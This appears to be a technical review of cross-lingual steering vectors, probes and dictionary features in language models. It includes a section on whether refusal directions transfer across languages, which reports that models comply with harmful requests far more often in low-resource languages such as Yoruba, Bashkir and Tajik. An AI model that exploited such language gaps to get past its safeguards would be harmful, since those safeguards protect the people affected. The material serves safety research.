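The figurative-language study by Liu and colleagues tests how much of a vector other languages share. For each language and figure of speech, they contrasted up to 500 figurative examples with literal image captions in the same language, so the language offset should largely cancel. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and tested them on 500 captions per language. The languages were English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. An earlier version of the study also covered simile, in English and Chinese.

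Within a language, steering significantly raised the rate of the intended figure in 61 of 88 combinations of model, language and figure. It worked best for metaphor (21 of 24) and worst for sarcasm (6 of 16). Liu and colleagues then applied each vector to the other languages without retuning. Across these 408 tests, the average rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4%, with 233 significant increases and 6 significant decreases. The rate rose by 17.2 points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

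English vectors had no general advantage here, unlike in Schut and colleagues' tests. On the three figures available in all six languages, English vectors gave the smallest or second-smallest average gain in three of the four models. In the Qwen models, their averages are low partly because they exclude English prompts, which respond strongly to steering, and include Bengali prompts, which hardly respond.

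To separate the shared part, Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors from all the other languages. They used this average, m, as a steering vector, and also removed its direction from the native vector v:

r = v − (v·m)m, with m of length one

They rescaled r to the original length before using it. The table shows how many percentage points each vector added to the rate of metaphor in Qwen3-8B.

| Language | Native vector | Average of other languages | Native vector with that average removed |
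|---|---|---|---|
| English | +29.6 | +53.8 | −7.6 |
| Spanish | +15.0 | +46.6 | −8.8 |
| German | +15.0 | +45.0 | −1.4 |
| Chinese | +37.2 | +39.6 | +30.4 |
| Italian | +55.8 | +27.8 | +48.0 |
| Bengali | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.2 |

In English, Spanish and German, the average of the other languages' vectors (m) worked better than the native vector (v), and removing m's direction from v left nothing useful. The Italian vector kept most of its effect after the same removal. But rescaling makes the remainder look more important than it is. If v has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with m, the remainder has length 0.6, and rescaling it to length 1 makes it 1.67 times as strong as it was inside v.

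The Italian remainder may also reflect the data rather than the language. The English and Spanish metaphors come from the same corpus, while the Italian ones come from a separate archive. The German metaphors come from a third source but follow the English pattern, so the choice of corpus can't explain everything.

Across all models and figures, the average of the other languages' vectors raised the rate above the unsteered level in 77 of 88 cases. The remainder still did so in 52 cases, but when Liu and colleagues averaged over the figures, it did worse than the native vector in every model and language. Much of what makes these vectors work is therefore shared across languages.

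The shared part is less specific to one figure of speech than these results suggest. On English and Chinese prompts, the average vector for the intended figure raised that figure's rate from 16.1% to 25.3%. An average of vectors for the other figures raised it to 22.8%, about three-quarters of the gain. Since every vector contrasts figurative text with captions, some of what the languages share may be a move away from caption style. When literal sentences from the same corpora replaced the captions, the average gain from native metaphor vectors in Qwen3-8B fell from 5.8 points to −1.8.

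A small pilot with 50 pairs per language gives better evidence of a shared metaphor direction. Each pair expressed roughly the same meaning figuratively and literally, as in "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". The English vector from these pairs raised the metaphor rate in Chinese from 49% to 83%, and the Chinese vector raised it in English from 30% to 83%.

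Steering also made the text less coherent. In Qwen3-8B, the share of outputs scoring below 2 out of 4 for coherence rose from 1.5% to 20.9% when the vector came from another language. The main scores don't directly test for drift into the wrong language. They measure the figure of speech and coherence, so a continuation in the wrong language could still pass.

### Averaging vectors over languages

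If a researcher has contrast pairs in K languages, the average of the K vectors is

v̄ = (a₊ − a₋) + (1/K) Σ (s₊ − s₋), with the sum taken over the languages

Averaging the vectors from K languages keeps the shared property at full strength and shrinks each language's own part to 1/K. In the plane above, averaging the English vector (4, 1) with vectors from four other languages that have no English component gives (4, 0.2). The average also contains the other languages' own parts. If all five parts have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their combined length in the average is about 0.45.

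Averaging needs labelled pairs in several languages, and it removes language-specific parts even when they are useful. In Liu and colleagues' study, the average of the other languages beat the native vector in 42 of 88 cases and did worse in 42. Using the average halved the gain for Italian metaphor in Qwen3-8B and reduced it from 38.2 to 20.7 points for Bengali metaphor in Ministral-3-8B. Even so, the average did best in all four models when the study counted only outputs that had the intended figure of speech and a coherence score of at least 2. In Qwen3-8B, 20.3% of outputs met both conditions with the average, compared with 17.1% with native vectors.

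Averaging can't remove a flaw that all the datasets share, such as using captions for every literal half. It also can't prevent drift that any large enough push would cause.

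## The dispute over a universal refusal direction

Researchers have claimed more sharing across languages for refusal than for most other behaviours. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a model uses nearly the same refusal direction in every language in which it reliably refuses harmful requests. Later studies of languages with less data found much weaker transfer. Part of the disagreement is about which languages the claim covers, and the rest comes from how each study chose its harmless requests. That choice affects the direction as much as the choice of harmful requests does.

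### Fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages and called the collection PolyRefuse. The harmful requests come from three safety test sets, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. For each language, the researchers subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. The resulting directions were roughly parallel across languages, with the closest match around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

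Adding the English direction reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages. German and Thai directions worked about as well. The exception was Yoruba, where the English direction only reduced compliance from 58% to 28%. In both this study and Ivanova's, removing directions derived from languages with reliable refusal also affected refusal in nearly every language. Removing those derived from Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik mostly had little effect.

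Wang and colleagues use "safety-aligned" loosely. Their paper highlights compliance rates above 10%, a level Qwen2.5-7B exceeded in ten of the 14 languages, but it still treats German (13.5%) and Thai (21.0%) as safety-aligned. Only Yoruba, with compliance between 57% and 83% depending on the model, clearly falls outside the group. The study therefore has good evidence only about languages in which models usually refuse.

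### Three languages with weaker refusal

Yoruba might be unusual, so Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and tested Qwen2.5-14B on them. Adding the English direction reduced compliance to about 1% in Belarusian but left it above 40% in Bashkir and Tajik. In those two languages, as in Wang and colleagues' Yoruba test, compliance fell by slightly more than half.

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and sorts the languages into three tiers: safety-aligned (English), partially aligned (Belarusian) and strongly misaligned (Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba). Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30, and the Belarusian direction was close to it at that layer. The Tajik direction was most similar to the English one at earlier layers, around 20 to 25, and the Bashkir direction at later layers.

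The number of speakers doesn't explain the tiers, since Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian. On a common 0-to-5 scale of language-technology resources, Belarusian scores 3, the same as Thai, while Yoruba scores 2 and the other two score 1. But Belarusian is closely related to Russian, so the model may handle Belarusian requests partly through what it learned from Russian. Three languages are too few to separate these explanations.

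The directions from Bashkir and Tajik may also be weak simply because they were computed from too few examples. Wang and colleagues' method, which Ivanova follows, keeps only the harmful requests that the model seems about to refuse, then samples 128 of them. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training requests per language. If Qwen2.5-14B refused these as rarely as it refused the test requests, only about 31 would remain in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. The filter uses the first token of the answer, so the actual numbers may differ. A direction averaged over so few examples would be noisy even if the model represented refusal in Bashkir exactly as it does in English.

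Both studies report the effect of adding a refusal direction only for harmful requests. Adding one can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the fall to 1% in Belarusian doesn't show that the model still answered ordinary questions. Aziz and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal and found that, in Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B without steering refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. The similar rates suggest that the model mostly refuses for reasons unrelated to harm, perhaps because it doesn't understand the request. With only the figure for harmful requests, a reader would conclude that the model has a weak safeguard in Yoruba.

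Ivanova's results come from one model and requests machine-translated into three languages. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, without native knowledge of the three target languages, and was least confident about Bashkir.

### Separating harmful from harmless requests

If the refusal direction is shared, why do models comply so often in some languages? Wang and colleagues' answer is that the activations for harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated in those languages, so harmful requests don't move far enough along the direction to trigger a refusal. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance from the other requests in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group:

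silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A language's silhouette score is the average over all requests. It is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The table lists Wang and colleagues' compliance rates for harmful requests, followed by these scores.

| Model | English | German | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9%, 0.496 | 3.5%, 0.218 | 82.9%, 0.317 |
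| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6%, 0.389 | 13.5%, 0.241 | 74.0%, 0.288 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4%, 0.306 | 1.4%, 0.288 | 56.6%, 0.230 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba scores higher than German, although both models comply with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact group, which raises the score even when the two groups are close together. The score therefore doesn't explain why these two models refuse more often in German than in Yoruba.

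In Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova found a much closer match between separation and refusal.

| Language | Compliance before steering | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

The difference between English (95% interval 0.345 to 0.377) and Belarusian (0.155 to 0.195) is well outside sampling error. The intervals for Tajik and Bashkir touch, so their order is uncertain. All five scores come from layer 30 and one token position, which may not suit Bashkir and Tajik. Yoruba scored 0.288 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.085 in the 14-billion-parameter one, so scores from different models or layers are not comparable.

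A low silhouette score also doesn't mean a probe would fail. Distances between activations depend on every direction in which requests vary, including topic, length and wording, whereas a probe can use just one. Suppose activations vary independently along 1,000 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 along each, and harmful and harmless requests differ by 10 on average along one of them. Two requests in the same group are then about 44.7 apart, and two in different groups about 45.8 apart. The silhouette score is about 0.02, but a probe along the direction that separates the groups would rank almost every harmful request above every harmless one.

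This may explain why Aziz and colleagues, using an extended PolyRefuse, found good separation in languages where models rarely refuse. One direction built from ten high-resource languages gave an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst cases. Harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

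Aziz and colleagues therefore disagree with Wang and colleagues about the cause, but not about the direction. Aziz's group argues that the models usually represent the harm but don't act on it.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* challenges the shared direction itself. The researchers translated harmful questions from an English dataset called Do-Not-Answer into four African languages. Native speakers corrected the literal translations, then wrote localised versions that sound more natural in their communities. Let r_en be the English refusal direction and r_t the same difference of means in the target language. The study's main measure is

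retained component = 100 × (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en)

The table gives results for literal translations at layer 16. A value of 100% means the translated harmful and harmless requests are as far apart along the English direction as the English originals are. A negative value means the harmful requests lie on the wrong side.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
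| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

All but one of the values are below 10%, and half are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where the localised version also scored about 28%. This is consistent with native speakers' judgment that Llama refused better in Swahili than in the other African languages.

The retained component equals the cosine similarity of the two directions multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.46 and the Swahili difference was 0.59 times as long as the English one, which gives 27%. A Swahili difference of that length would have scored only 59% even if it had been perfectly parallel to the English one, so a low score can partly reflect length. Length can't explain the negative values, though, because a ratio of lengths is never negative.

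Within each language, the directions for literal and localised requests had cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. The paper treats this as evidence that the models represent the two versions as similar in meaning but don't connect either to refusal. However, each direction is the mean for one version of the harmful requests minus the same mean for safe requests in that language, and this shared term alone can make the directions nearly parallel. Suppose the two harmful means lie one unit from a common point, in perpendicular directions, and this point lies five units from the safe mean in a third direction perpendicular to both. The cosine similarity is then 25/26, or 0.96, although the two versions share only their offset from the safe requests.

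An example from Mistral is also weak support for the claim that the models understand but fail to refuse. The paper describes a Swahili answer about finding a buyer for stolen goods as coherent and compliant. But according to the notes on the same example, the model failed to understand the literal request and had only limited understanding of the localised one.

The researchers also trained safety probes on English. These separated safe from unsafe English requests almost perfectly, but their confidence on harmful requests in the African languages varied widely by layer. It was often low for Hausa and Twi but relatively high for Swahili in both Llama and Mistral, even though the retained component for Swahili in Mistral was negative. The paper reports the average probability the probes gave to harmful requests, not whether they ranked these above safe ones. A language offset could raise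 or lower that average without affecting the ranking.

### The choice of harmless requests

The low retained components may say as much about the safe requests as about the models. The English safe requests come from a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts. The Twi ones come from an English–Twi translation corpus, whose sentences needn't be requests at all. Those in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili come from Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions and answers, or a dataset derived from it. None are translations of the English safe requests, so each direction contains the difference between two datasets as well as the difference between harmful and harmless:

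r_en = h + d_en and r_t = h + d_t

Here h is the part due to harm, assumed to be the same in both languages, and d_en and d_t are the dataset differences. If h has length 1, d_en and d_t each have length 3, and all three are perpendicular, the retained component is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This result would be typical of the table even though the model represents harm identically in both languages.

PolyRefuse translates the same English requests into every language, so each language has nearly the same dataset difference between safety test prompts and Alpaca instructions. This shared difference can make refusal directions look similar even when the languages represent harm differently. For example, if two languages share a dataset difference of length 3, and their harm directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to it and to each other, their refusal directions have a cosine similarity of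 9/10. The parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence of a shared harm direction than they seem. The steering results are stronger evidence, because a vector that only made a request look less like an Alpaca instruction would have no obvious reason to cause refusal in a dozen languages.

Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that the datasets matter a great deal. They used the same Qwen2.5-7B model, also tested Amharic and Swahili, and read layer 15 instead of layer 16. Their direction ranked harmful requests above harmless ones much better than chance, whereas the other study's retained components for both languages were slightly negative. For harmful requests to lie further along nearly the same direction on average in one study and less far in the other, the directions or the requests must differ substantially.

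Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, show that good separation can also depend on easy harmless examples. They trained English probes on two sets of requests. The easy set contrasts harmful requests with Alpaca instructions, much as PolyRefuse does. Even a classifier that used only the length of the request had an AUROC of 0.688 on it. The hard set is XSTest, in which the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, as when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. Length alone scored 0.534 there. (The paper's description of XSTest calls both halves safe, presumably by mistake.)

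In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes trained on the easy set had an AUROC of at least 0.977 in all nine target languages. On the hard set, the English probe scored 0.997 in English and between 0.931 and 0.993 in the six high- and medium-resource languages, but only 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Aya-Expanse-8B had similar results, including 0.547 in Amharic.

Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their results show that easy tests can't establish that this representation is intact. But they trained no native probes, so another direction might separate the Amharic requests much better. For each set, they also chose the layer with the best English score, which was layer 13 of 28 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard one. The layer that is best for English can transfer badly, as it did with problem difficulty,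 so part of the drop may come from reading a later layer. Machine translation may also have blurred the small differences in wording that make an XSTest request harmless.

### What "universal" can mean

The evidence indicates that refusal directions from English, German or Thai are close to interchangeable in languages where a model already refuses most harmful requests. The model could instead have learned a separate refusal mechanism for each language, in which case adding a Thai direction would do little in Polish. The Belarusian results suggest that the finding extends somewhat further, to a language in which the model complied with about a quarter of harmful requests.

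Wang and colleagues' claim of a universal refusal direction doesn't extend to every language the model can process. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* sometimes conflicts with their work only because it uses "universal" in this broader sense. The paper acknowledges that models of the size it tested have no explicit safety training in African languages, so its results are outside the scope of Wang and colleagues' claim. Wang and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold for languages with extremely little data.

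In languages where models do not reliably refuse harmful requests, a direction that detects harm may not be enough to cause refusal. Aziz and colleagues show that a single direction can detect clearly harmful requests in many low-resource languages, though Balani and Panda's results leave open how well it handles less obvious cases. In Amharic, a classifier that Aziz and colleagues calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples flagged 83.6% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B. Even after the method added the refusal direction for the flagged requests, the model failed to refuse about 62% of them. But in Gemma-2-9B, nearly all the remaining failures in low-resource languages were requests that the classifier had missed. Whether a shared direction is enough to produce refusal therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

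These studies don't show whether transfer fails in a language because the model never learned to refuse in it or because the model understands it poorly. Both are probably true for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba. A better test would be to train a model to refuse in one of these languages without otherwise improving its command of the language, then check whether the English direction works there. If it did, "universal" could describe how models learn to refuse in any language, and the current failures would mostly be due to missing safety training.

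## Subtracting each language's mean activation

If an English probe ranks Thai texts correctly but puts them on the wrong side of its threshold, a researcher can correct this without Thai labels by shifting the Thai activations so that their mean matches the English mean. The shift can't help a probe whose direction is wrong for Thai, and it can make the probe less accurate if the property it detects is more common in one language's sample than in the other's.

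### How the shift works

The researcher runs the model on a sample of texts in each language, records the activations at the layer and token that the probe reads, and averages them by language. Call the averages μ_en for English and μ_t for the target language. Before the probe reads a new target-language activation x, the researcher adds the difference:

x ← x + (μ_en − μ_t)

The two samples should contain the same kind of text. If the English sample is news and the Thai one is chat, the difference between the means also includes the difference between news and chat. The researcher has to know the language of each input to pick the right mean. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a lightweight language detector for this.

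### Language means in older models

The method comes from work on encoders, which are trained to fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, credit it to Pires and colleagues, who noticed in 2019 that subtracting the average difference between two languages made it easier to match sentences with their translations in the encoder multilingual BERT. According to *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), this works because part of the information about language is a position in the model's representation space.

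Libovický and colleagues assumed that a sentence's vector is the sum of a part for its language and a part for its meaning. Averaging a language's sentence vectors mostly cancels the individual meanings, so the mean mainly reflects common features of the language, such as its function words. They estimated each language's mean from about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and subtracted it from that language's sentence vectors. When the task was to find a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates, this raised average accuracy over six languages from 77.6% to 83.8% in multilingual BERT and from 88.3% to 92.3% in XLM-R, a later encoder. A linear map fitted on translated sentences reached 98.3% and 99.6%.

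Subtracting the mean did almost nothing for a task that depends on finer differences in meaning. The task was to predict how much correction a machine translation needed, using its similarity to the original sentence. After subtraction, the correlation was still below 0.01 in both models. With the linear map, it was 0.16 in multilingual BERT and 0.19 in XLM-R.

After the subtraction, a linear classifier could still identify which of 73 languages a sentence was in with 85.3% accuracy, compared with 96.0% before. This is surprisingly high, because a linear classifier fitted in the usual way would have nothing to learn if all the languages had exactly the same mean. With older word vectors, the accuracy did fall to chance. It may have stayed high here because the estimated means didn't exactly match those of the classifier's data.

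*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) compared 88 languages in XLM-R after subtracting each language's mean activation. In layers 6 to 11 of 12, the remaining difference between two languages was, on average, about the same as rotating one language's activations by less than five degrees or stretching them by a factor of less than 1.6. This is encouraging for mean subtraction, but it only shows that activations vary along similar directions in each language, and two languages could still use the same direction for different things.

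The means also carry information that the model uses. When Chang and colleagues shifted activations from one language's mean to another's and projected them onto the second language's main directions, the share of predicted tokens in the second language rose from 10% to 47%. Shifting activations inside a running model may therefore change its output language. Researchers can avoid this when probing by shifting only a copy of the activations for the probe to read.

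*A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020) extends the idea by using the difference between two languages' means to move activations from one language to the other. *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) removes several directions that encode language, instead of only a mean. *SHIFT* (2026), on multilingual search, still uses the 2020 method as a baseline.

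### Threshold and ranking

For any text in the target language, the probe's score after the shift is

w·(x + μ_en − μ_t) + b = (w·x + b) + k, where k = w·(μ_en − μ_t)

Like the offset in the Dutch example, k is the same for every Thai text, so the shift can change accuracy and predicted probabilities but not the AUROC within Thai. The shift is equivalent to lowering the Thai threshold by k. Gopal and colleagues similarly added a constant to the model's answers in Marathi, but they needed labelled pairs to choose the constant.

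Suppose a probe scores English negatives (texts without the property) at −2 and English positives at +2. A language offset lowers every Thai score by 3, so Thai negatives score −5 and positives −1. With its threshold at zero, the probe misses every Thai positive, although its AUROC on Thai is 1. If half of each sample is positive, the average score is 0 in English and −3 in Thai. Aligning the two means then adds 3 to every Thai score, which returns the scores to −2 and +2.

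*Shared Doubt* trained a probe on French to predict whether a model's answer is correct. In languages distant from French, the probe's ranking of answers worsened more clearly than its calibration. Adding a constant to every score in a language can't fully repair this loss, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Silma's English-trained hallucination detector also ranked Arabic answers worse than chance, even though Alansari and colleagues had already removed uniform shifts between the two languages.

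Subtracting each language's mean can change the AUROC calculated over several languages together, which matters to an operator who sends the highest-scoring texts in any language to a reviewer. With an offset of −3, this pooled AUROC is already 1, because Thai positives at −1 score above English negatives at −2. With an offset of −5, Thai positives fall to −3, below the English negatives. If all four groups are the same size, a quarter of the comparisons between a positive and a negative are then wrong, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. The subtraction raises it to 1 without improving the ranking within either language.

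### When positives are rarer in one language

A language's mean activation depends on how many positives are in the sample. Let p_en and p_t be the shares of positives in the two samples, s the difference between the average scores of positives and negatives, and d the language offset. If s is the same in both languages, the shift adds

k = −w·d + (p_en − p_t)s

The first term cancels the offset. The second is an error, which disappears only if the two shares are equal.

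Suppose there is no offset, but 50% of the English sample is positive and only 5% of the Thai sample is. The average score is then 0 in English and −1.8 in Thai. The shift therefore adds 1.8 to every Thai score, which is the difference in positive shares (0.45) times the separation (4), and the average Thai negative moves from −2 to −0.2. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the share of negatives above the threshold rises from 2.3% to 42%. Among 1,000 Thai texts, the probe would raise about 400 false alarms instead of 22, and it would catch about one more of the 50 positives.

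*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves that when only the class proportions change, matching the means moves the threshold in the wrong direction. In the Thai example, positives are rare, so the threshold that gives the fewest errors is about 0.74, but matching the means has the same effect as lowering it to −1.8. An average of −1.8 could also come from a balanced Thai sample with an offset of −1.8, where adding 1.8 would be exactly right, so you can't distinguish the two cases from the mean alone.

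Aligning two sets of representations can greatly reduce accuracy when the classes are in different proportions in each set. In an experiment on handwritten digits in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021), the digits were equally common in the training images, but their shares ranged from 5% to 20% in the target images. A classifier trained without alignment had an accuracy of 0.99 on the target images. When training forced the two sets of representations to match, accuracy fell to 0.67. That method matches whole distributions, so the result is only weak evidence of how much a mean shift alone would reduce accuracy.

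If the means are taken from translations of the same texts, every language has the same share of examples with the property, provided the property depends only on content, as whether a premise is false does. But the probes of Paganelli and colleagues predict whether a model will solve a problem, and Qwen3-4B solves the same problems far less often in Swahili (14.5%) than in English (71.6%). If the average success and the average failure were 4 units apart along the probe's direction, this difference in solve rates would cause an error of 0.571 × 4, or about 2.3 units, enough to lift the average failure in Swahili above the threshold.

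Another solution is to take both means from negatives only. *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) does this to detect impaired speech, calculating each language's mean from healthy speakers. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) has a different purpose, tracing which parts of a model support a decision, and estimates mean activations from equal numbers of examples from each class. Both approaches need labels, but for a rare property, English labels may be enough. If the researcher compares English negatives with unlabelled Thai text that is 5% positive, the error is only −0.05 × 4, or −0.2.

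### Mean shifting on false-premise questions

Xiao and colleagues tested the shift on their probes for questions with false premises. In a smaller experiment with English, Thai and Chinese, they compared means from about 480 translated questions with means from about 7,000 unrelated questions per language. The table gives the average accuracy of transferred probes in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Layer | No shift | Means from translated questions | Means from unrelated questions |
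|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

The shift raises the probe's accuracy by 22 points at layer 4 but by only half a point at layer 18. The language offset therefore seems to cause much of the failure in early layers but very little in the layers where a researcher would want to put the probe. Even at layer 4, the shifted probe may still detect very little, because its accuracy is about 75%, which a probe could get by labeling every premise true.

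From layer 5 onwards, unrelated questions worked nearly as well as translations, so the method doesn't need parallel text. It also doesn't need much text, because the probe uses only one number from the means, k. In the example with scores around −2 and +2, 480 balanced texts would give a language's average score with a standard error of about 0.1.

Across all eight languages, mean shifting substantially improved transfer, but the transferred probes still performed worse than native probes. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the languages' activations also differ in orientation and in how widely they spread along each direction.

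### Fitting a linear map

To correct these differences too, Xiao and colleagues fitted a matrix M that converts target-language activations into English ones. They chose M to minimise the total squared error over pairs of translated questions:

Σᵢ ‖x_en,i − M x_t,i‖²

There are far fewer questions than entries in an activation, so many matrices fit the pairs equally well. The standard choice is the smallest one, given by the pseudo-inverse. With this map, the transferred probes nearly matched native ones. The map needs parallel text, since each activation must have a counterpart in the other language, but a few hundred pairs were enough.

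A linear map can change the ranking as well as the threshold, because it gives the probe a new direction:

w·(Mx) + b = (Mᵀw)·x + b

The new direction Mᵀw is exactly what you would get by fitting a linear probe in the target language to reproduce the English probe's scores on the English versions of the same questions. In this experiment, the English probe was also trained on those questions. With about 480 questions and thousands of entries per activation, it can fit its training labels almost perfectly, so fitting a probe to its scores is nearly the same as fitting one to the labels. The mapped probe is then close to a native probe trained on translated, labelled data, so their similar performance isn't surprising.

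The result is still useful in practice, because a researcher with labelled English questions can translate them. But it is weaker evidence that one linear map aligns two languages in general. A stricter test would fit M on translated sentences unrelated to the probe's training questions. Xiao and colleagues suggest using larger parallel corpora for this.

In Qwen2.5-14B, some mapped probes beat native ones. The best accuracy on Thai, 88.3%, came from a Chinese probe at layer 30, and the best on Khmer, 88.2%, came from a Malay probe at layer 29. These are the highest scores over many layers and source languages, so some of the advantage is probably luck.

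### Shifts and rotations in 2026

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, also compared a shift with a fitted map, but they edited activations inside the running model and measured the model's own answers. Eight models judged 1,500 claims as true or false in English and seven other languages. The researchers used half the claims to fit the corrections and the other half to test them.

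Their preferred correction also rotates the activations. It subtracts each language's mean, applies the rotation that brings the target activations closest to those of the English translations, and adds the English mean. They apply this at up to three layers, which they choose using truth labels. The table gives the average AUROC on languages other than English.

| Correction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
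| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |

The shift can raise AUROC here because the shifted activations then pass through further nonlinear layers. The shift alone achieved 43% of the full gain and the rotation alone achieved 74%, since the two effects overlap. The correction helped Arabic in Llama-3B most, raising AUROC from 0.523 to 0.841. Fitting the rotation on mismatched claims reduced the average AUROC to 0.621, so the gain depends on pairing each claim with its translation.

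The unconstrained map did worse than no correction, although a similar map worked well for Xiao and colleagues. The difference probably depends on whether a probe or the model's later layers use the mapped activation. A probe uses one direction, so errors in the others don't affect it, while the later layers use many. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the map on 750 pairs in spaces with 3,072 to 8,192 dimensions. Unlike a rotation, such a map deletes any part of a new activation that lies outside the span of the fitted examples and rescales the rest.

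*ORBIT* (2026), on checking claims against evidence that includes images, proposes the length of the offset as an early warning. In Qwen3-VL, accuracy was lower when the evidence was in a language with a longer offset (correlation −0.986). Steering with the offset raised accuracy in low-resource languages by 2.12 points. A long offset may partly reflect that the model handles a language badly, in which case removing the offset won't fix the underlying weakness. The length is also only a rough guide for a probe, since an offset perpendicular to w doesn't change the probe's score.

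When labels are available in several languages, training a probe on them is a better option than shifting. Paganelli and colleagues trained a probe on the same number of prompts as the English probe, but split them evenly across ten languages. For Qwen3-4B, it closed about 40% of the gap in AUROC between the English probe and native ones, and its errors in predicted probability were about a third as large as the English probe's. In their routing experiment, adjusting the English probe's scores with a single curve for all languages reduced the average error only from 12.5 to 9.9 percentage points and left the AUROC unchanged.

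## Dictionary features and their English labels

A dictionary feature with an English label can fail in another language in several ways. For example, a feature labelled "deception" may fail on a Thai text in which someone lies because the dictionary represents Thai activations poorly, leaving whatever the model encodes about the lie in the error term ε(x). The dictionary may also represent the activations well but through other features, while this one stays at zero. Or the feature may fire in Thai for reasons that the label doesn't mention. Anyone who relies on the label in Thai assumes that none of these failures occurs, and evidence against one is often weak evidence against the others.

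### Dictionaries trained on English and on 21 languages

The usual test of a dictionary replaces the model's activations with their reconstructions, which drops ε(x), and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Brinkmann and colleagues used this test to check their mostly English dictionary on other languages. A dictionary can pass it and still miss a particular concept, because most predictions don't depend on that concept.

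In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries that differed only in their training language. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia text split equally among 21 languages. Each SAE had 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens, about 123 million in total, so the multilingual SAEs got only about 6 million tokens per language.

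They judged each dictionary by how well its features could control the language a model writes in. For each language, they averaged every feature's strength over texts in that language and subtracted its average over the other languages. Adding a multiple of these differences to the feature strengths should push the model towards that language. In the main test, they prompted the model in one language, such as Chinese, to translate an English sentence, and steered it towards answering in another, such as Russian. The table shows how often the output was in the intended language and the output's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

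| Model and layer | Intended language, English SAE | Intended language, multilingual SAE | COMET, English SAE | COMET, multilingual SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | 52.2% | 54.4% | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 23 | 21.7% | 24.3% | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | 62.1% | 58.2% | 60.4 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 60.9% | 57.0% | 71.6 | 73.3 |

In Al Ghussin and colleagues' table, multilingual training improved quality, sometimes by very little, but it did not always improve language control. In Llama, the English SAE produced the intended language about 4 points more often than the multilingual SAE. Results on a second task, summarising English articles in another language, were also mixed. The researchers nevertheless conclude that multilingual training consistently improves both language control and quality.

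Even a large difference would say little about reconstruction. After steering, Al Ghussin and colleagues add the error term back, so the next layer receives

x + α Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ

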